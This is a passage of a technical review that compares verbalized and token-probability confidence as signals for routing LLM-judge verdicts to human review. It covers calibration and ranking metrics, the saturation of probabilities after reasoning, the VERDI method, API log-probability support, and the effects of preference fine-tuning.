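# Verbalized and token-probability confidence as signals for sending LLM judgments to human review

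## What a judge's confidence is for and how it is scored

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to judge an output, usually text written by another model. Its verdict is its final decision on one item, such as whether an answer passes or which of two replies is better. Researchers use judges to rank models, and developers use them to pick training data or hold back toxic replies. Judges make mistakes, and they produce far more verdicts than people can check. So people look for a confidence signal, a number for each verdict that should rise with the chance that the verdict is right, and check the verdicts where it is low.

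Four confidence signals are in common use: the probability the model assigns to the words of its verdict, the confidence it states when prompted, agreement among repeated calls to one judge, and agreement among different judges. The field has two standards for choosing between these signals, and they can give opposite answers about which is better.

### Verdicts, and why people cannot check them all

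In the simplest format, the judge answers yes or no on one criterion. For example, in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* by Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), the prompt contains a question, a student's response and one rubric item, and the model answers whether the response satisfies that item. A judge can also give a score, say from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100, or choose the better of two answers. A yes-or-no verdict or a choice is right if it matches the reference label. Scores need a rule for what counts as right, such as being within one point of the human score.

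A verdict alone sorts items only coarsely. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges rate the same 15,406 responses under five formats. On the 0–100 scale, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values, mostly multiples of five, and the scale was equivalent to one with about 7 to 12 equally used levels. Under a yes-or-no format, two or more responses tied for the top score in 77–78% of prompts. The study was about selecting training data, not finding errors, and it took one fixed verdict per item, but the same problem affects human review. If a judge marks 800 items "pass", the verdict gives a reviewer no reason to open one before another.

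Judges that compare two responses can also favour one position. When Gondara and colleagues put the same response in both slots, two of their judges correctly declared a tie more than 95% of the time. The third, Nemotron-3-Nano, did so in only 42.3% of cases and heavily favoured the first slot in the rest. A useful confidence signal should flag these errors.

Human labels would settle the matter, but they are slow to collect. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives the example of evaluating a million pairs of answers. At one minute a pair, this would take one person more than eight years of full-time work, and careful human evaluation collects several opinions on each pair. LLM judges are much cheaper. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a price per 1,000 verdicts of about $12 for GPT-6 Astra and about four cents for JEV, a service that returns label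 probabilities and no text.

### The review queue

The judge gives a verdict on every item, and some procedure assigns each verdict a confidence. The items usually go into a queue sorted by confidence, with the most doubtful first. People check from the front until their time runs out, and the system accepts the remaining verdicts. Escalation means sending an item either straight to a person or first to a stronger judge, instead of accepting its verdict. The review budget is the share of items that people can check, and coverage is the share whose verdicts the system accepts. If people use the whole budget and no stronger judge is used, coverage is one minus the budget.

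Without calibrated confidence, according to *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), practitioners must either trust every judgment or review everything by hand, which defeats the point of automating. Published tests of human-review queues often involve no human reviewers. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge that is unsure whether an answer is correct first retrieves evidence from the web, and the system flags the item for human review if the doubt remains. The experiment then drops flagged items from the automatic evaluation without anyone reviewing them. This is a reasonable way to test a signal, but it assumes that the reviewer gets the item right.

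### Calibration and ranking

For $n$ verdicts, let $c_i$, between 0 and 1, be the confidence in verdict $i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration requires this at every level of confidence:

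$$P(z = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

No finite sample can verify that condition at every $p$, so researchers group verdicts into bins of similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\lvert B_m \rvert}{n} \, \bigl\lvert \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr\rvert$$

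Here $B_m$ is the set of verdicts in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the fraction of them that are right, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their mean confidence. Zero is perfect. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - z_i)^2$$

Ranking is a separate matter. It concerns only whether right verdicts tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the numbers are. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one right verdict and one wrong verdict at random, with confidences $c^{+}$ and $c^{-}$. Then

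$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

A value of 1 means that every correct verdict has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that the signal ranks them no better than chance. Some papers, including Li et al., treat errors as the class to detect and score them by one minus the confidence, which gives the same number.

A deployed system also has a cutoff. If it accepts every verdict with confidence of at least $\lambda$, then

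$$\text{coverage}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{c_i \ge \lambda\}, \qquad \text{accuracy}(\lambda) = \frac{\sum_i z_i \, \mathbf{1}\{c_i \ge \lambda\}}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{c_i \ge \lambda\}}$$

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, plot the error rate among accepted items, which is one minus this accuracy, against coverage to show every trade-off possible with a signal. How to choose $\lambda$ belongs in the discussion of the review rule.

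### One judge, two signals

In one example, a judge makes 1,000 verdicts, 200 of them wrong, and people can review 200 verdicts. Signal A is 0.80 for every verdict. Signal B is 0.99 for the right verdicts and 0.97 for the wrong ones.

| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (ten equal bins) | 0 | 0.186 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.188 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Errors caught in 200 reviews | about 40 | 200 |

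Signal A puts all 1,000 verdicts into one bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so the gap is zero. Every comparison between a right and a wrong verdict is a tie, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Reviewers have to pick 200 items at random, and about a fifth of those will be errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) similarly note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help identify which answers are wrong.

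With signal B, all the verdicts again fall in one bin, from 0.9 to 1.0. Mean confidence there is 0.986 and accuracy is 0.80, so the ECE is 0.186. (Bins narrow enough to separate 0.97 from 0.99 would raise it to 0.202, because ECE depends on the binning.) Yet the 200 least confident items are exactly the 200 errors, so the reviewers find all of them.

Researchers report three of the table's four measures as evidence that a signal is good, and two of those three give the better score to the signal that is useless for review. The Brier score's failure is the more surprising, because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest probabilities minimise it in expectation, and it gives credit for ranking as well as calibration. Here the penalty for being 97% sure of 200 wrong verdicts outweighs that credit.

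Rescaling confidences can change ECE without changing AUROC. Replacing each confidence $c$ in signal B with $\sigma(1000(c - 0.98))$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, turns 0.99 into 0.99995 and 0.97 into 0.00005. ECE falls from 0.186 to almost zero. AUROC stays at 1 because it depends only on which of two confidences is larger, and a strictly increasing function preserves that order. Rounding to one decimal place is not strictly increasing. It turns both of signal B's values into 1.0, and AUROC drops to 0.5.

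With some labelled items, a developer can fit a curve to calibrate a signal that already ranks items well, though the fit may not hold on the next workload. No curve can make signal A rank items, because any function of a constant is another constant. Ranking is therefore the first property to look for when a queue has a fixed budget. Geifman and El-Yaniv took this view, writing that a confidence function for selection needs only to rank coherently. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense disagree, and consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration.

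They have a point when someone reads the confidence as a probability. The sum of $1 - c_i$ over all items is then the expected number of errors. For signal A this sum is 200, the actual number of errors, but for signal B it is only 14. A manager who used signal B to decide how many reviewers to hire would hire far too few, and one who accepted everything above 0.9 would accept all 200 errors. Calibration also matters when items from several judges go into one queue, because a 0.9 from one judge must mean the same as a 0.9 from another.

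### Small budgets

AUROC can also mislead, even about ranking. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* reports a long-standing complaint from medicine that patients do not come to the doctor in pairs, one sick and one well. The same applies to a judge's verdicts, which do not reach reviewers in pairs of one right and one wrong. Reviewers work from one end of a ranked list, and with a 5% budget they see only the first 5% of it.

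*Auditing the Judge* (2026) makes the link exact. Let $R_m$ be the share of all errors that reviewers catch when they check the least confident fraction $m$ of the items, and let $\pi$ be the share of verdicts that are wrong. Then

$$\int_0^1 R_m \, dm = \frac{\pi}{2} + (1 - \pi)\,\text{AUROC}$$

For a given error rate, AUROC therefore amounts to an average of error recall over every review budget from 0% to 100%. If a team can check only 5% of items, budgets of 60% or 90% still count as much toward the AUROC as its own.

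Two more signals for the same 1,000 verdicts show how much this can matter. Signal C ranks 50 errors at the bottom and ties the other 950 verdicts. Signal D ranks 200 correct verdicts at the top and ties the other 800. Both have an AUROC of 0.625. With 50 reviews, signal C catches 50 errors, while signal D catches 12 or 13, barely more than the 10 that random picking would find. With 800 reviews, signal D catches all 200 errors and signal C catches about 168.

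The remedy is to measure at the budget the team will have. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) argues for precision or recall among the top $K$ items when $K$ is known in advance, and for AUROC when $K$ is unknown or varies. Medical researchers sometimes compute the area under only part of the ROC curve. This helps, but the comparison then depends on which part they choose and may lack the statistical power to distinguish two markers. AUROC is still worth reporting because it lets readers compare papers that assume different budgets.

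### What counts as wrong

All these formulas assume we know $z_i$, whether each verdict is right. That is reasonable for arithmetic, but for helpfulness or toxicity the reference is usually a vote. Jung and colleagues, for example, define the human label as the one most annotators chose, so a verdict counts as wrong when it differs from the majority.

ECE can mislead when only a narrow majority of annotators agree. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary classifier that always predicts the label chosen by the most annotators, with confidence equal to the share who chose it. If 60 of 100 annotators choose a label, the classifier predicts it with confidence 0.6. Its accuracy is 1 because it always matches the majority, but its confidence is well below 1, and ECE counts the difference as error. The paper tests this on ChaosNLI,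 a dataset of sentence pairs that were selected because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, with 100 human labels per pair. The imaginary classifier had an ECE of 0.25, while an ordinary trained classifier that was right 74% of the time had an ECE of 0.14 and so looked better calibrated.

They conclude that confidence should match the share of people who agree. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects that this share is not the probability that the majority is right. If there is a true answer and people's mistakes are independent noise, a 60% majority among very many voters is almost certainly correct, so a confidence of 0.6 is far too low. This objection is sound for factual questions but much weaker for matters of taste, where the 40% in the minority have made no mistake. If a team scores a judge against majority labels, the judge's confidence should estimate its chance of matching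 the majority, even on an item that splits people 51 to 49.

The choice also affects reviewers. The example of signals A and B assumed that a reviewer always restores the reference label. On an item that splits people 60 to 40, a randomly chosen reviewer has a 40% chance of overturning a verdict that matches the majority. The review rule should specify whether such items belong in the queue.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, attribute part of the problem to the question raters are asked. A rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable has to pick one, and the single label produced by the vote doesn't record that doubt. They suggest asking raters to mark every option they consider reasonable. In their test, five commercial models rated the toxicity of comments, and the judge ranked best by the usual validation performed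 34% worse than the one they would have selected by allowing for several reasonable answers.

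## Reading confidence from the probabilities of verdict tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some APIs return the logarithms of the largest probabilities along with the text. A yes-or-no verdict is usually a single token, so getting its probability requires no extra computation, which makes it the obvious confidence signal to try first. This probability is informative when the judge answers at once, but when the judge writes out its reasoning first, it is often close to 1 whether or not the verdict is right.

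### From log-probabilities to a confidence

Suppose a judge must answer yes or no, and the interface returns the five most likely tokens at the position of the verdict:

| Token | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | −0.65 | 0.52 |
| "No" | −1.56 | 0.21 |
| "yes" | −1.83 | 0.16 |
| "no" | −2.81 | 0.06 |
| "The" | −3.51 | 0.03 |

"Yes" and "yes" are the same verdict, and their combined probability is 0.68. The two spellings of "no" have a combined probability of 0.27, and the remaining 0.05 is on tokens that are not verdicts. Dividing both sums by their total, 0.95, gives 0.716 for yes and 0.284 for no, so the verdict is yes with a confidence of 0.716. Using only the top token would give a confidence of 0.52.

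In symbols, let $T(v)$ be the set of tokens that spell label $v$, and let $\ell_t$ be the log-probability of token $t$. Then

$$q(v) = \sum_{t \in T(v)} e^{\ell_t}, \qquad \tilde{p}(v) = \frac{q(v)}{\sum_u q(u)}, \qquad c = \max_v \tilde{p}(v)$$

$c$ is at least 0.5 with two labels and at least 0.2 with five, so confidences from different formats need calibration before they go into one queue.

Confidence has to be calculated at the token that states the verdict. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), the researchers asked ChatGPT for a research quality score and limited the reply to five tokens. At an early position in one reply, the most likely token was "Score", with probability 0.77, and the only digit among the five candidates returned was "3", with probability 0.0006. Renormalising over the scores at that position would give 3 a confidence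 of 1, so the researchers used the first token in the reply that was itself a score. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for the format they had prescribed, such as "Rating A:". If it was missing, they used the last position where valid verdicts held more than half of the total probability. For open-weight models that answered without reasoning, they wrote the start of the reply themselves so that the next token had to be the verdict.

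Interfaces also limit how many token probabilities they return. The ChatGPT study could get only five alternatives per position and assigned zero probability to every score not listed. This limit hardly matters for yes-or-no verdicts, but on a scale from 0 to 100 it can leave out much of the distribution.

Some verdicts, such as "partially correct", take several tokens. Multiplying their probabilities penalises long labels, so some researchers take the geometric mean:

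$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the tokens of the verdict. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) applies this formula to replies in JSON, a structured text format that programs can parse. It averages over only the value of the answer field, because four-fifths of the generated tokens were format syntax and a longer explanatory field. Software that enforces a format removes every token that would break it and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so the probabilities it reports are no longer the model's own. The study therefore ran the finished reply through the model again without this restriction and used the probabilities from that pass.

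### Weighted scores and swapped pairs

G-Eval is the best-known use of these probabilities in judging, but its output is a better verdict and not a confidence. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, asked GPT models to rate summaries from 1 to 5 and found that one digit, often 3, dominated the ratings and that many summaries tied. They replaced the printed digit with the average of all the scores, weighted by probability:

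$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

On a set of summaries with human ratings, the weighting raised the average rank correlation with those ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. By another correlation measure, Kendall's tau, GPT-4 did better without the weighting (0.446 against 0.418), which Liu and colleagues attributed to ties inflating that measure. GPT-4 did not return token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 20 sampled replies.

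The probability-weighted average doesn't show how confident the judge is, which a reviewer needs to know. A judge that is certain of a 3 and a judge split evenly between 1 and 5 both score 3.0. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies the method to a 0–100 scale, where a judge with 60% on "30" and 40% on "40" scores 34. Confidence has to be calculated from the distribution itself, using either its largest probability or its standard deviation with the sign reversed.

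When two responses each get a weighted score, the gap between the scores shows how strongly the judge prefers one. Wang and colleagues tested this on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with a known better response. When GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 9 without reasoning, the most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs. On those pairs, the weighted scores had 72% accuracy, where a tie counts as 50%. Differences too small to change the most likely score can therefore help identify the better response.

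Judges that see both responses in one prompt bring back the problem of position. The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the order swapped, and average:

$$\bar{p}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[p(A \mid A \text{ first}) + p(A \mid B \text{ first})\bigr]$$

If response A gets a probability of 0.90 when shown first and 0.30 when shown second, the average is 0.60, a weak preference for A. A judge that gives 0.95 to whichever response comes first averages 0.5, which sends the pair to the front of the review queue, whereas a single order would have given 0.95. When Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B choose between two responses or declare a tie, averaging the probabilities before picking a winner gave 73.1% accuracy on RewardBench. Picking a winner in each order and then combining the two verdicts gave 56.7%, mostly because contradictory verdicts became ties. Using both orders requires a second call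 for every pair.

### Why reasoning pushes the probability towards 1

Let $r$ be the reasoning trace that a judge writes before its verdict. The judge's overall probability of reaching verdict $v$ on item $x$ is a sum over all the traces it could have written:

$$p(v \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(v \mid x, r)$$

One call produces one reasoning trace $r$, so the log-probabilities of the verdict token give only $p(v \mid x, r)$, the probability of the verdict given the input and that particular trace. The trace has normally stated the conclusion before the verdict, so the verdict token mostly repeats it.

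Suppose 70% of the reasoning traces for an item end in verdict A and 30% in verdict B, and the model assigns a probability of 0.999 to whichever verdict the trace reached. The overall probability of A is 0.7 × 0.999 + 0.3 × 0.001, or about 0.70. But every call returns 0.999 for its own verdict, so the probability from a single call can't distinguish this item from one where all the traces agree. Repeated calls can estimate the overall probability.

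*G-VEval* (2024), a method for scoring image and video captions with GPT-4o, writes the expected score as the same sum and notes that one trace is a good approximation if the expected score hardly varies between traces. That condition holds only on easy items, and reviewers most need to see the contested ones. *AXIS* (2025) has the model reason step by step and then weights the scores from 1 to 5 by their token probabilities. After such a trace, nearly all the weight will tend to fall on one score, so the weighting probably adds little. The original G-Eval largely avoids this problem because its "chain of thought" is a list of evaluation steps that the model writes from the criteria alone, and the form it fills in for each item has fields only for scores.

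Wang and colleagues measured the effect of reasoning on judges by taking the standard deviation of each verdict distribution, with the options rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o chose between two responses on RewardBench, the average standard deviation fell from 0.065 without reasoning to 0.002 with it. Llama-3.1-8B, the smaller model, kept much more of its spread, falling from 0.318 to 0.215, so the degree of saturation differed between the two models.

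A narrower spread would do no harm if right verdicts still ranked above wrong ones. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested this ranking in models that answer questions about images. It scored each signal by its prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if rejecting the least confident answers removes errors as fast as possible and 0 if it does no better than rejecting at random. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, the probability of the answer scored 0.432 when Qwen3-VL-8B answered directly, 0.219 when the prompt asked for reasoning, and 0.011 in a version of the model trained to reason. Accuracy rose over the same three conditions, from 63.6% to 70.4% to 80.3%. The drop in the ratio was smaller on MMMU-Pro-Vision, a set of expert-level questions, where the reasoning-trained model scored 0.357, against 0.450 for direct answers.

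Their best evidence for the cause comes from editing the traces. They took 3,900 answers whose reasoning mentioned the answer, replaced each mention with a blank, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The ratio was 0.141 with the original reasoning and 0.475 with the mentions blanked out, close to the 0.498 for answers without any reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Trace length probably doesn't explain the difference, because longer traces went with lower confidence. These models were answering questions, not judging, but the mechanism requires only that the conclusion appear before the answer token.

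A judge that gives its verdict before any explanation avoids this, and the effect on accuracy depends on the model and the format. When Wang and colleagues removed reasoning and read preferences from the averaged probabilities, GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing between two RewardBench responses rose from 88.6% to 90.5%. The accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on pairs from MT-Bench, but it reached 81.6% without reasoning when the model scored each response separately. A judge can still explain its verdict afterwards, but it then writes the explanation to fit the verdict.

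### Values above 0.999

The most extreme figures for an LLM judge are in *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026), a study from the job site Indeed. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, between 99.4% and 100% of the verdict probabilities were above 0.999. *VERDI* studied judges that compare a claim with a source document, write an analysis and give a yes-or-no verdict in JSON. It used three public datasets. SummEval supplied 1,681 summaries to check for consistency with news articles, FEVER supplied 500 claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and SciFact supplied 500 scientific claims with biomedical abstracts.

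Qi and colleagues attribute this to the JSON format, but their judge also writes its analysis before the verdict, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. Enforcing a format alone doesn't produce such values, because removing forbidden tokens leaves the ratio between the permitted ones unchanged. In the earlier yes-or-no example, allowing only lower-case answers would have given 0.73 instead of 0.72. Training can also push probabilities to extremes.

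The table gives the AUROC of the verdict probability, the value it would have with the order reversed, and the AUROC of VERDI, the alternative signal the paper proposes.

| Dataset and judge | Token probability | Reversed | VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.371 | 0.629 | 0.717 |
| SummEval, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.373 | 0.627 | 0.681 |
| SummEval, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.417 | 0.583 | 0.654 |
| SummEval, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.325 | 0.675 | 0.637 |
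| FEVER, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.523 | 0.477 | 0.737 |
| FEVER, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.494 | 0.506 | 0.699 |
| FEVER, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.421 | 0.579 | 0.648 |
| FEVER, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.479 | 0.521 | 0.560 |
| SciFact, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.511 | 0.489 | 0.910 |

Qi and colleagues conclude that saturation leaves "no variance for calibration to exploit", and describe the signal as reduced to a constant. Their own SummEval result contradicts this. A constant signal would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, but they report 0.371, with an uncertainty of 0.03. The values above 0.999 therefore still varied, and wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than right ones. Interfaces return enough digits to preserve these differences. For example, one log-probability in the ChatGPT study was −0.0009120595059357584, a probability of about 0.99909.

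A backwards signal is usable if its direction is known, so fitting a logistic curve to the token probabilities could help on SummEval, although Qi and colleagues write that it would not. If a transformation such as $\log(1 - c)$ first spread the probabilities out, the curve could take a negative slope, and the AUROC would rise to about 0.63. For Qwen3.5-27B, the reversed signal would reach 0.675, above VERDI's 0.637. Qi and colleagues are right about SciFact and three of the four FEVER rows, where the AUROCs are too near 0.5 for reversal to matter.

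The harder problem is that the relationship between token probability and correctness changes direction with the task. On the company's own data, correct verdicts from the same GPT-4.1-mini did tend to have higher token probabilities. These data have human labels for whether generated text about jobs and candidates meets various criteria. The paper reports both token probability and stated confidence for four of these criteria. The error counts below are calculated from the judge's accuracy on 476 items per criterion.

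| Criterion | Errors (approx.) | Token probability | Stated confidence | VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains attributed claims | 6 | 0.912 | 0.851 | 0.806 |
| Attributed claims are accurate | 57 | 0.716 | 0.632 | 0.825 |
| Skills are relevant | 51 | 0.840 | 0.610 | 0.877 |
| Avoids overpromising | 19 | 0.602 | 0.735 | 0.459 |

Token probability beats stated confidence on three of the four criteria. The comparison on whether the text contains attributed claims means little because it rests on only six errors, and another criterion has only 19. Token probability does better on both criteria with more than 50 errors, by a wide margin on one. But stated confidence needed a different prompt and a separate run, so the two columns may not describe exactly the same verdicts.

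The token probabilities must also have been less saturated on these data. For verdicts on the accuracy of attributed claims, the average probability differed by 0.044 between right and wrong verdicts, which could not happen if nearly all the probabilities were between 0.999 and 1.

It is unclear why the order reverses on SummEval. The judge may assign slightly higher probabilities to one verdict, yes or no, and give that verdict more often when it is wrong than when it is right. AUROC would then fall below 0.5 even if the probabilities did not separate right from wrong answers within either verdict. Computing AUROC separately for yes and no verdicts would test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a team needs labelled items from its own workload to know whether to review the verdicts with the highest or the lowest probabilities.

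### VERDI's alternative

VERDI measures how well the judge's written reasoning supports its verdict, instead of using the verdict's probability. The prompt tells the judge to list the claims, check each against the source and combine the results. Software then computes three measures from this written reasoning. Step-verdict alignment is the share of reasoning steps whose local conclusion agrees with the verdict. Claim-level margin is the share of claims on the majority side. The evidence grounding score is the share of quoted passages that occur in the source, with longer quotations counting for more. A logistic regression combines these measures with counts of words, hedging words, negations and quotations. VERDI needs no log-probabilities or further calls to the judge.

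The idea is that when a judge makes a mistake, its steps often contradict its conclusion. On the accuracy of attributed claims, alignment averaged 0.925 for correct verdicts and 0.685 for errors. But a judge's steps can also agree with a wrong conclusion. On FEVER, 59% of errors had an alignment of 0.8 or more, usually because the judge had misread the evidence, and no consistency check can find those errors.

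Alignment also works poorly under a common kind of rule, where a single failure decides the verdict. In the paper's worked example, two of three claims about a candidate check out and one is made up. The instructions require a "no" if any claim is made up, so "no" is correct. By the definition of alignment, only one of the three steps supports that verdict, although Qi and colleagues report two of three. Either score makes the correct verdict look doubtful because most of the claims checked out.

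VERDI's margins in the tables deserve some caution. Qi and colleagues were evaluating their own method, and they trained it on labelled examples from each dataset. They used none for the token probability, not even to set its direction. VERDI's advantage shrinks on unfamiliar data. Weights learned on FEVER scored 0.623 on SummEval, and weights learned on the company's data scored 0.517 there. The alignment measure may also contribute less than its prominence suggests. On the company's data, plain counts of things like hedging words scored 0.843 alone, slightly better than all seven features together (0.832). On FEVER the structural measures helped more, raising the score from 0.690 to 0.750.

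The result also depends on how the software decides what a step concluded. When it used keyword patterns, alignment had an AUROC of 0.821 for the accuracy of attributed claims and 0.528 for the relevance of skills. When it used a small language-inference model, the figures were 0.666 and 0.886. Anyone adding a new criterion would need to try both methods.

The case for VERDI is strongest when a single call provides no other confidence signal. GPT-5.4-mini returns no log-probabilities when it reasons, and in that setting VERDI scored 0.755 on SummEval, 0.662 on FEVER and 0.798 on SciFact. On three of the company's criteria, it flagged 18% to 23% of verdicts and caught 71% to 88% of the errors, while random selection would have caught about 18% to 23%. These figures use the cutoff that best separated right from wrong verdicts, chosen with the labels known, so a cutoff fixed in advance would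 probably do somewhat worse. Compared with a method that samples five reasoning paths for each item, VERDI scored clearly higher on a 500-item FEVER test (0.737 against 0.582) but only slightly higher on SummEval (0.667 against 0.652).

### Which providers return log-probabilities

Qi and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, Anthropic's interface returned no log-probabilities for any Claude model. OpenAI's reasoning models did not return them while reasoning was on, and GPT-5.4 returned them only with reasoning effort set to "none". Several other providers documented no support for log-probabilities.

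Posts on developer forums are consistent with this. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another thread on that forum, a developer who wanted confidence scores for classification labels turned reasoning off and got log-probabilities for plain text, but got an empty list when the reply had to follow a JSON schema. Older models without reasoning are less restricted. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirms that requesting the top 20 tokens at each position works with GPT-4.1-nano.

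The evidence is thinner for Google's Gemini models. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, rejected a request for log-probabilities as unsupported. A reply in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* states that log-probabilities were not yet available for Gemini through its OpenAI-compatible interface.

Forum posts describe one user's request on one day, and providers change these settings without much notice. Before relying on token probabilities, a team should check the provider's current documentation and send a test request with the exact model, reasoning setting and output format it plans to use. An interface can accept the request and still return no probabilities, as the JSON case shows. Anyone running an open-weight model can compute every probability, as Qi and colleagues did for Qwen3.5. Some services, including JEV,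 sell label probabilities directly.

Losing access to token probabilities may matter less than it seems for reasoning judges, because the verdict token's probability would often have been close to 0 or 1 anyway. It matters more for teams that want a quick verdict in strict JSON without reasoning. They may have to ask for a bare "yes" or "no" in plain text and build the JSON record themselves.

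## What preference fine-tuning does to those probabilities

Most LLM judges go through several stages of training. Pre-training fits the model to ordinary text, one token at a time. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, does the same with example replies. Both objectives favour probabilities that match how often each token comes next in the data. Preference fine-tuning then makes the replies that people prefer more likely, rather than matching those frequencies, and this often pushes token probabilities towards 0 and 1.

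A review queue can still work if fine-tuning shifts the probabilities of all items in the same way. It works less well if some items overtake others for reasons unrelated to whether the verdict is right. Most experiments measured calibration, so the effect on ranking is less certain.

### How reward changes the odds

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from human choices between replies and then gives each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$. Training raises the average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model $p_0$, which is the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, give the distribution that maximises this objective:

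$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For a judge that answers with verdict A or verdict B and nothing else, dividing one probability by the other cancels $Z(x)$, and taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(B)} = \log \frac{p_0(A)}{p_0(B)} + \frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\beta}$$

The log-odds of the two verdicts shift by the reward gap divided by $\beta$. Suppose the reference model gives A a probability of 0.60, or odds of 1.5 to 1. With a reward gap of 1 in favour of A and $\beta = 0.25$, the log-odds rise by 4, which multiplies the odds by about 55 and raises the probability of A to 0.988. The calculation doesn't depend on whether A is right. A gap of the same size in favour of B would have reversed the verdict and given B a probability of 0.973.

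A smaller $\beta$ makes the shift larger. With no penalty, the optimal policy puts all the probability on the reply with the highest reward, even if another reply's reward is almost as high.

If the judge reasons before its verdict, the reward applies to the whole reply. The shift in verdict probabilities then depends on the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the replies that end in each verdict, so a verdict can become more likely because the reasoning leading to it is better written.

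Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model, but has the same optimum as methods that use one. At that optimum, the reward gap between two replies is the log-odds that a person prefers one to the other. If 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B, the gap is 0.405. With a reference model split evenly between them and $\beta = 0.1$, the tuned model gives A a probability of 0.983. It would give A a probability of 0.6 only with $\beta = 1$.

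Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute poor calibration to this effect, known as preference collapse, in which the model favours a reply more strongly than people do. They argue that the effect extends to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not that option is correct. Training only approximates the optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

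### What a temperature can undo

Temperature scaling is the standard repair, and Guo and colleagues made it popular for neural networks in 2017. For a two-label verdict with confidence $c$, it divides the log-odds by a number $T$:

$$c_T = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T} \log \frac{c}{1 - c}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A developer usually picks the $T$ that makes the right and wrong verdicts in a labelled sample most likely. The arithmetic is the same as for sampling temperature, but it applies to recorded probabilities and leaves the verdict unchanged.

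Whether this works depends on how the tuning changed the probabilities. The table shows two items whose verdicts had probabilities of 0.80 and 0.60 in the reference model.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| **Uniform sharpening:** log-odds multiplied by 2.5 | 0.970 | 0.734 |
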